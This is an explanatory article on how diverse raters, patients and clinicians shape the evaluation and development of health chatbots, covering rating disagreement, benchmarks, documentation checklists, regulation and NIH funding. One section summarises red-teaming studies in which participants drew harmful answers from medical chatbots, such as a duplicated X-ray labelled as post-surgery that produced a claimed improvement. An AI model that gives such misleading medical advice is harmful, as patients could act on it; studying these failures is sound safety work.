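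This is some of the clearest evidence that demographics affect a judgement about health AI. But it concerns raters and doesn't show that developers of different ages or ethnicities would build different systems. It also means that a company could halve its reported rate of bias by recruiting older raters, without changing its chatbot.

### Whether more flags mean better detection

Consumers flagged 42.9% of the answers they saw. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have noticed problems that the experts missed, flagged answers they disliked for other reasons, or been cautious when a question needed medical knowledge. The researchers can't choose between these explanations because the study had no independent record of which answers were biased.

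The researchers could check a few of the answers. Other researchers had written nine questions to test whether chatbots repeat debunked ideas about race, and five raters from each expert group judged the answers. One Med-PaLM 2 answer contained the false claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts flagged it. The older model's answer was correct that skin thickness doesn't depend on colour, yet two equity experts considered the false answer less biased, and only one preferred the correct one. Most raters also did not flag answers that recommended kidney-function equations with a race term.

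One answer about skin shows that a panel of qualified people can miss a well-documented myth, but it can't establish how good either group is at finding errors. The raters had a lot to think about and typically spent about a minute on each item, so they may have missed the myth partly because they were tired or rushed.

Agreement between raters isn't much help either, because it was only slightly above chance. The published agreement scores imply that two physicians gave the same verdict on about 87% of the mixed set's answers. Two people who each flagged 7.8% of answers at random would agree on 86%, because both would leave most answers unflagged. Equity experts agreed on about 70% of answers, compared with 66% by chance.

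### One vote or a majority

When raters disagree, developers need a rule for turning several verdicts into one. Suppose three raters judge an answer independently and each has a 0.2 probability of flagging it.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance that the answer counts as biased |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater flags it | 1 − 0.8³ | 48.8% |
| A majority flags it | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ | 10.4% |

Two developers with the same raters and the same chatbot answers could report different rates of bias, one saying that nearly half of the answers are biased and the other that a tenth are. Raters with similar training may make the same mistakes, as the male engineers in the coding experiment tended to, and the two figures would then be closer.

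The details of the majority rule also affect the measured rate of bias. On the mixed set, a majority count reduced the rate of bias reported by consumers from 42.9% to 21.0%, and the rate reported by equity experts from about 22% to 8.0%. These drops are larger than a plain two-out-of-three rule would produce if raters judged independently. Raters could choose no bias, minor bias or significant bias, and the count appears to treat an answer with one vote for each as unbiased, even though two of the three raters reported bias.

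Majority voting works well when every rater can recognise the problem and individuals sometimes slip, but badly when only one rater has the relevant knowledge. Suppose the clinic network's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 50 of them contain a fault that only a former walk-in patient would recognise, such as telling people to get a form from an office that turns away anyone without insurance. One of the three raters is a former walk-in patient, and she spots 90% of these faults. The other two can't recognise them, and each of the three wrongly flags 5% of answers for unrelated reasons.

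| Rule | Faulty answers found (of 50) | Sound answers flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater | 45 | 135 |
| Majority | 4 | 7 |

The majority rule discards nearly all the correct flags from the only rater who can recognize the faults, because her flag counts only when a colleague happens to flag the same answer by mistake. The any-rater rule finds 45 of the faults, but three quarters of the answers it flags are false alarms. If a specialist needs five minutes to check each of the 180 flagged answers, the review will take 15 hours.

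False alarms increase as the panel grows. If ten raters each wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, about 40% of those answers will draw at least one objection. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) illustrates this with language models that screened interviews for depression. Two models disagreed about 40% of the people interviewed, and with ten models there was at least one dissenter for 94%. The chance of at least one dissent would also rise with the size of a human panel.

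The any-rater rule is better for deciding what to investigate than for reporting how biased a system is. Pfohl and colleagues used it this way. They took 121 answers that at least one of three physicians had flagged in an early trial, looked for patterns, and wrote new questions to test for the same failures. For instance, they noticed that Med-PaLM 2 often failed to challenge prejudiced questions, so they added this failure to their list of biases.

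### The people behind current benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers, so whoever writes the scoring criteria decides what a good answer is. OpenAI developed HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as which facts to include and whether to avoid jargon. Neither account mentions patients, although patients could probably judge jargon better than physicians.

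The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the language model that does the scoring, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for imitating physicians, but it doesn't show that patients would agree with the scores.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders.

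Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts depended on which physician did the grading, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians weren't the main cause. Another 15.8% depended on the criterion. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it, so different physicians could still have reached different verdicts on the same answer.

Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement. When a conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of raters disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers can supply missing context, such as the patient's age or what care is available nearby, more easily than they can resolve an open medical question. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer test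 cases would still leave most of the disagreement.

Newer benchmarks also rely heavily on clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes a successor that uses clinicians' conversations with AI, with every example reviewed by three or more physicians. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents that deal directly with patients. A jury of language models scores the agents, and licensed clinicians checked its scores. The jury and the clinicians differed by at most one point in 79% to 93% of cases, with the lowest agreement on safety.

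*DischargeBench* (2026) tests chatbots that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. It uses simulated patients, which physicians judged for realism. The physicians approved them at least 91% of the time on every measure and objected most often to their personalities. Physicians meet many patients, but they see them in consultations, not at home with their medicines and a confusing letter. People who have recently left hospital would be a valuable second check on realism.

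*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) gives the public a larger role. Its 15,275 questions came from 621 contributors in 16 African countries. Fifty-eight clinicians judged whether answers were correct, harmful or incomplete. Another 321 raters, who had no clinical training, judged whether answers to consumers' questions were relevant, helpful and suited to local conditions, but not whether they were correct.

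This division makes sense, but the non-clinicians may not have been able to tell whether the detail in an answer was true. They generally preferred the language models' answers to the clinicians' shorter ones, perhaps because they liked fuller explanations. The 10,000 consumer questions also came from people imagining a situation, such as a roommate with stomach pain, and some of these people were clinicians. Real patients might have asked different questions, and not always in English, the benchmark's only language.

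A much smaller study supports keeping the two kinds of judgement separate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions that people had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness between the chatbots, while the laypeople gave all three similar ratings. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. A developer who consulted only physicians might therefore have made the chatbot less useful to patients. But the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and at least nine had studied or were studying at university, so they did not represent patients well.

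These laypeople were easily satisfied, while the consumers who rated Med-PaLM 2 objected to 42.9% of its answers. One likely reason is that the researchers asked the laypeople whether answers were useful, clear and trustworthy, but gave the consumers a list of biases to look for.

### Groups that try to make a chatbot fail

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail, writing their own questions instead of rating answers to someone else's. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers tried on four versions of ChatGPT. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, and a third of those were biased.

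Some of the bias appeared only when people compared answers. When asked to write medical histories, ChatGPT gave an imaginary white patient a supportive family and a teaching job, but described an imaginary Black patient as divorced, lonely and fond of basketball. A rater who saw only one of these histories might have found nothing wrong with it.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that put 46 people into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. In about two hours, they found 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. In one case, someone uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the chatbot described a significant improvement. In another, a chatbot in the role of a knee surgeon recommended replacing the knee of a patient whose symptoms pointed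 to a trapped nerve. A person without medical training could have thought of the X-ray test but might have found the knee answer convincing.

Neither exercise shows how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the participants were looking for failures, and the workshop's groups didn't record good answers. The models are also old, and individual failures don't always persist. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures had disappeared, in some cases from the same model. Updates can also introduce failures. Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts that the oldest model had answered appropriately and at least one newer model had not.

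Neither paper lists patients among the participants, though patients can do this work. Patients and carers helped the developers of the Chinese chatbot PreA look for harmful answers. Someone who has slept in a car might ask how to keep insulin cold there, a question that may never occur to a hospital doctor.

### A procedure for the clinic network

The network could test its chatbot in six steps.

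1. List the mistakes that would matter and who would recognise each one. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, a walk-in patient can spot advice that assumes a regular doctor, and someone who is still learning English can spot an unclear instruction.
2. Recruit at least three people for each kind of knowledge, since one person's verdict could reflect personal strictness. Vary their ages and ethnicities, and record these if they agree. Ask each group about what it can judge, but let everyone comment on anything.
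3. Mix in 20 answers with known faults and 20 that specialists have checked and found sound. This gives the developers a rough measure of what raters catch and how often they raise false alarms. It is only rough, because a group that catches 12 of the 20 faults has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.
4. Collect each verdict and the reason for it before the raters talk to each other. Save the individual verdicts as well as the average, and report the results for each group separately.
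5. Investigate every flag that mentions possible serious harm, even if it comes from one person. For milder complaints, wait until two people object or one gives a reason that someone can check.
6. Repeat the test after every update with the same questions, some new ones and, as far as possible, the same raters. If the raters change, the developers can't tell whether a better score comes from the chatbot or from the panel.

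Who settles a disagreement should depend on what it is about.

| Complaint | Who settles it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | A specialist in the subject | By checking the research |
| It leaves out something that a group needs | Patients from that group and a clinician | The patients describe what is missing, and the clinician checks that adding it is safe |
| It is insulting or relies on a stereotype | Several people from the group it describes | They explain the problem and judge a new version |
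| It is hard to follow | Patients | They explain the answer in their own words |

The developers should then fix problems in order of how much harm they could do and how many people they could affect, not how many raters complained. Suppose eight raters dislike the chatbot's cold tone, and one pharmacist notices that it tells patients who miss a dose of a blood thinner to double the next one. The developers should correct the dosing advice first.

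## Recording and requiring diverse input

Suppose a hospital in another city wants to use the clinic network's model and chatbot, and the network's managers say that a diverse team built both with help from a patient panel. The hospital couldn't tell from a photograph of the team or a list of panel meetings whether the developers' or patients' knowledge changed the software.

To find out whether diverse input affected a health AI tool, a hospital needs to see what someone asked for while a decision was still open, what the team decided, and what difference the request made. The hospital should also be able to phone the person who made the request, because teams tend to describe their own work too favorably. Developers' published documents usually contain only part of this information, and most rules on the subject are voluntary.

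### The Team Card

Developers already publish standard summaries of their datasets and models. *Introducing the Team Card*, published in March 2025, proposes a similar document about the developers themselves. The card has five parts, and the last column shows what the clinic network might write.

| Part | What the team records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint ("positionality") | How members' backgrounds and training may affect their choices, where bias might arise, and what they did about it | "Neither data scientist has ever been uninsured, so the free clinic's nurse reviewed our choice of target" |
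| Roles and expertise | Members' skills, and who looks after ethics, regulation and patients' interests | "A nurse, a doctor, a social scientist and two data scientists" |
| Institutions | Members' employers, and contact with regulators and ethics committees | "The network employs four of us, and the free clinic employs the nurse" |
| Place | Where members work and where they tested the system | "We have tested the model in one city" |
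| Identity | Characteristics such as ethnicity, gender, class and disability | "One of us has been a patient at the free clinic" |

The paper also suggests recording, under identity, why the team chose its problem and its proxies. This is an odd place for these reasons, but they may be the most useful part of the card for an outsider. If the makers of the cost algorithm had published their reasons for using cost in place of illness, a health services researcher could have challenged them. The paper uses that algorithm to illustrate how a card might help, but only in hindsight, because the algorithm's makers never filled one in.

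The 16 people who proposed the card tested it on themselves while writing the paper. They admit that most of them work for US institutions, and that their education and ties to prominent hospitals may make them too positive about medical AI. A reader probably learns more from these admissions than from the card's list of 12 ethnic and cultural identities. The team also found that it needed deliberate discussion, as well as social diversity, to produce different ways of thinking.

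Writing a paper is very different from building a model, so this trial run can't show that a card makes software fairer. The team hopes that cards will eventually provide data on whether diversity reduces bias. But cards are voluntary, and developers who already worry about bias will probably publish most of them. Their systems might be fairer for that reason alone. Cards also have no standard format, which would make them hard to compare.

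Privacy is a more immediate problem. Team members are supposed to control what they disclose, but refusing can be awkward. If four people on a team of five describe their ethnicity and sexuality, everyone will notice that the fifth did not. Refusing is even harder if the manager asked.

Leaving out names does little to protect privacy on a small team. Suppose the network's card shows that one of its five members has had a mental illness. A random guess at who it is has a one in five chance of being right. If the card also shows that this member is one of the team's two data scientists, the chance rises to one in two.

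The paper's team left out photographs labelled with pronouns and LGBTQIA+ affiliation because of the risk of discrimination. It warns that readers of future cards might still identify individuals, and it also mentions the risks of stigma and tokenism. A statistician, for example, could reasonably object to appearing on a card mainly as the team's ethnic minority member.

One compromise is for the team to publish its skills, its gaps and the steps it took to counter bias, but to share details of identity only with an ethics committee, and only if team members agree. The hospital would lose little useful information, because it can't tell from a developer's background whether colleagues listened to them.

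### A checklist that accepts "none"

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test models for predicting illness or its outcomes. Under item 19, researchers should describe any patient and public involvement in the study "or state no involvement".

One sentence is enough to record whether patients or the public were involved. *Exploratory Mixed-Data Phenomapping and Risk-Enrichment Frameworks for Long-Term Mortality*, a 2026 study of deaths after heart attacks and similar emergencies, has a sentence explaining that no patients or members of the public took part. This lets readers distinguish a team that involved nobody from one that forgot to report involvement. Shankar and colleagues found that many researchers leave even this out.

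In the second of two surveys about what to include in the list, 69% of respondents considered item 19 desirable or essential, just below the 70% threshold. Only three of the 200 participants gave patient representation or engagement as one of their fields. The organisers kept the item for further discussion, held an unplanned meeting with nine public contributors, and put it to a vote at a final meeting, where it passed.

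Other checklist items could give outsiders more information about particular decisions. Researchers should explain why they chose the outcome and whether they assessed it in the same way across social groups. If the assessment depends on judgement, as when a model is trained on radiologists' grades of knee X-rays, they should also describe the assessors' qualifications and demographics. The checklist has no equivalent item for the model's developers.

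Collins and colleagues state that the checklist covers how researchers report a study, not how they should carry it out. A team can follow all 27 items without speaking to a patient.

Martens, Bakunda and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, suggest attaching involvement to specific items. They give three worked examples:

- A community advisory board could help researchers describe the people the model is for and the health inequalities among them.
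- Patients who join the research team could help define the outcome and explain why it differs between groups.
- Surveys, interviews or focus groups about priorities, mainly with clinicians, could help researchers judge whether the model will be usable.

They also connect these activities to PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for judging whether a study's methods are likely to bias its results. To show why patients might help, they cite a project in which a patient pointed out something the researchers hadn't thought of, that a model's accuracy could depend on whether people took their prescribed medicines.

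Linking involvement to a decision improves on item 19, which lets a team describe its meetings without naming anything they affected. But the examples are untested, and one person did the matching. The third example also seems to come too late. The checklist's usability items cover things like poor input data and the skills users need, which researchers usually write about once they have a model. Asking about priorities is most useful before then, since the answer might be that nobody needs the model. Martens and colleagues also mention this benefit.

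### Advisers who could change the words

A trial from Türkiye shows how to report limited involvement honestly. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) studied 120 people about to have surgery. Nurses spent five to seven minutes telling half of them that AI may support staff but doesn't replace them, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. The other half had a conversation of similar length about routine preparation. Nobody used an AI system in the patients' care.

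Three former surgery patients reviewed the materials before the trial. Six members of the public discussed the results after the main analysis. The researchers published a table of what these advisers contributed and what happened as a result.

| What the advisers did | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the patient materials | Cut technical and promotional wording |
| Commented on wording that made AI seem too certain or independent | Banned statements such as that AI is always accurate |
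| Discussed what the results meant | Presented them as evidence about communication, not about AI technology |
| Raised data privacy as a concern | Left it for future research |

The last row is especially informative because the trial did not change even though the advisers raised something that mattered to them. The researchers say this was because nurses couldn't explain data privacy accurately in such a short conversation. They also say the advisers had no authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis, and describe the involvement as consultation rather than co-production.

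The table still leaves out a contribution more important than most of those it lists. When explaining the size of the trial, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen mention that public contributors helped judge how much anxiety would have to fall for the change to matter to patients.

Patients who heard about AI scored 2.56 points lower for anxiety before surgery, on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers think the true effect is probably smaller, because patients rated their own anxiety and knew which conversation they'd had. The trial also can't show whether the advisers improved the script, because no group heard a version written without them.

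### What laws and codes require

Article 95 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is the most direct official text on team make-up. It provides for voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover "inclusive and diverse development teams" and stakeholder participation in design. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds gender balance and lists groups that might take part, such as trade unions, universities and consumer organisations. The list doesn't name patients, though a patient organisation could count as a civil society group.

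The same passage recommends clear objectives and indicators to measure them. For instance, a software association could promise that patients will vote on the choice of target in 80% of its members' projects by 2028. An outsider could check whether the association kept that promise, which isn't possible with a promise to "value diversity".

The Act's binding rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, cover areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 text amending the Act, is meant to simplify how the rules apply, so new duties on team make-up seem unlikely.

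Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021, and an international forum of regulators issued its own version in 2025. Both call for expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life, but neither specifies a demographic mix for the team.

In *Preventing Bias and Inequities in AI-Enabled Health Tools*, Locke, Parker and colleagues (2022) recommend that teams include people who understand the problem, the data, the differences between groups of patients, and how staff will use the results. They also point out that many administrative tools fall outside US device regulation. The clinic network's model, which picks patients for phone calls, might well be one of them.

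The US National Academy of Medicine, a non-profit body that advises on health policy, published a code of conduct for health AI in 2025. The code's six commitments include ensuring equity and engaging the people AI affects.

| Document | Is it binding? | Who it is for | What would count as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes under Article 95 of the EU Act | No | Companies and organisations that choose to join one | Meeting the targets in that code |
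| Good machine learning practice | No, though device laws are | Makers of medical devices that use machine learning | No fixed test, but a maker could show which experts took part at each stage |
| National Academy of Medicine code | No | Anyone who develops, buys, uses or oversees health AI | No fixed test, but an organisation could show which decisions patients influenced |
| TRIPOD+AI | Only if a journal or funder insists on it | Researchers who publish prediction models | Reporting every relevant item, even if the answer is "none" |

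These documents also support different parts of the advice to developers. Good machine learning practice is about expertise, the National Academy's commitment to engagement is about giving people a say, and the EU article covers both developers' backgrounds and participation. A company could therefore follow one faithfully and still neglect what the others recommend.

### Public money in the United States

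Funders can go further than a voluntary code by making diversity or involvement a condition of a grant. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, now does less of this than it used to.

In 2021, the US National Institutes of Health launched the Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Consortium to Advance Health Equity and Researcher Diversity (AIM-AHEAD). Govern reported for Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the programme was meant to address the lack of diversity among AI researchers and in health data. It began with a $50 million award for a coordinating centre in Texas. *Charge for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Consortium to Advance Health Equity* (Gregurick, April 2024) still used the programme's full name.

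The NIH's policies changed quickly after the Trump administration took office in January 2025:

- In March, the NIH stopped requiring applicants to submit plans for "enhancing diverse perspectives", according to Campus Reform's *NIH removes DEI requirements from grant applications*. Campus Reform is a conservative news site, and it credits Mother Jones with the original report.
- The same month, NIH's *Rescission of the Final Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025) withdrew a policy to bring the agency into line with the administration's priorities. That policy had described diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as integral to science, as Scientific American reported.
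- NIH guidance from that period told staff to have diversity-related language removed from some projects before making an award, according to Good Morning America.
- In August, the health department ended a long-running NIH programme to increase the number of researchers from minority groups (described in Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Ends Minority Health Research Program in Anti-DEI Push* (2025)).
- In December, NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025) set out how staff should review grants for alignment with the director's priorities.

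AIM-AHEAD survived, but the wording of its mission changed. It had earlier aimed to increase the participation of researchers and communities "currently underrepresented" in AI development. In NIH's *AIM-AHEAD Council of Councils Working Group* (2025), a May 2025 review, the aim is to broaden participation "across the US" and improve the health of all Americans, though reducing health disparities remains one of the goals. Given the timing, the change of administration is a likely reason for the new wording.

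The programme still pays for some community involvement. AIM-AHEAD lists 77 awards for its fourth year, 18 of them for small projects that community organisations lead jointly with researchers. One recipient is the Nashville Food Project. In July 2026, the NIH's lead for the programme helped present a review of its first five years at its annual meeting (AIM-AHEAD, 2026).

The working group found that AIM-AHEAD had trained 387 researchers and clinicians, but that its one-year awards were too short. Planning and recruitment took about four months, which left eight for training. Trainees then had to get permission to use health data, often from institutions with few staff to handle the paperwork. The group recommended awards of two or three years and better ways to measure the effect on communities. The number of people trained doesn't show whether they went on to build fairer models.

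The new wording also makes the programme harder for outsiders to judge. Its list of awards gives institutions and regions, so readers can't tell how many of the researchers come from the groups the programme originally set out to include.

### Four entries in a decision log

The clinic network can keep a good record without a law or a grant. It could use a table like the one from the surgical trial, adding columns for who made each decision and how the team checked the result. These four entries are invented.

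| Who raised what | Decision | What changed | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2: a panel member would rather have evening appointments than a model | The managers said no, because they had approved the budget in month 1 | Nothing | No check |
| Month 3: the free clinic's nurse warned that walk-in patients' records were missing | The managers refused to wait four months for them, but agreed to reconsider if the model missed more than half of the walk-in patients in need | The model missed seven of ten in month 6, so the network got the records and retrained it | The new model found six of the ten, up from three |
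| Month 5: the panel asked the team to leave out records of drug use | The medical director kept them and gave written reasons | The nurses who make the calls can no longer see these records | The model found 84 of 100 patients in need with the records and 75 without them |
| Month 8: two walk-in patients said that morning calls reach people at work | The managers and the panel agreed to try evening calls | Calls now take place on two evenings a week | With call times chosen at random, patients answered 61 of 100 evening calls and 38 of 100 morning calls |

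The nurse's entry is the best evidence of influence because her warning came before training, the managers agreed in advance what would change their minds, and the test result then led to a different model. The gain of three patients could still be luck.

The panel lost the argument about drug records, but its involvement wasn't tokenism, because the medical director followed the rule for disagreements that the panel had accepted beforehand. It also got a partial answer to its worry about being judged.

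The first entry is more troubling because the managers had already committed the money when the panel member spoke up, even though it was only month 2.

Over a year or two, the hospital could look for several signs of tokenism in a log like this:

- People's requests regularly arrive after the decision they concern.
- Leaflets and call times change, but the target, the data and the budget never do.
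- The managers "note" requests without giving a reason or naming anyone to act on them.
- One person speaks for a whole group in every entry.
- Nobody checks whether the changes helped.
- The log contains no refusals, which suggests that the organisers asked only easy questions or left out the awkward answers.

The share of patients' requests that managers accept is a poor guide to patients' influence. If managers agree to 18 changes of wording and refuse two requests to change the target, they can report that they accepted 90% of requests.

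Managers can also write a misleading log. The network could reduce this risk by dating each entry when the request comes in, saving the model before and after each change, and letting the person who made the request add their own account. The hospital could then pick two entries, including one for a refused request, and phone the people who made those requests.
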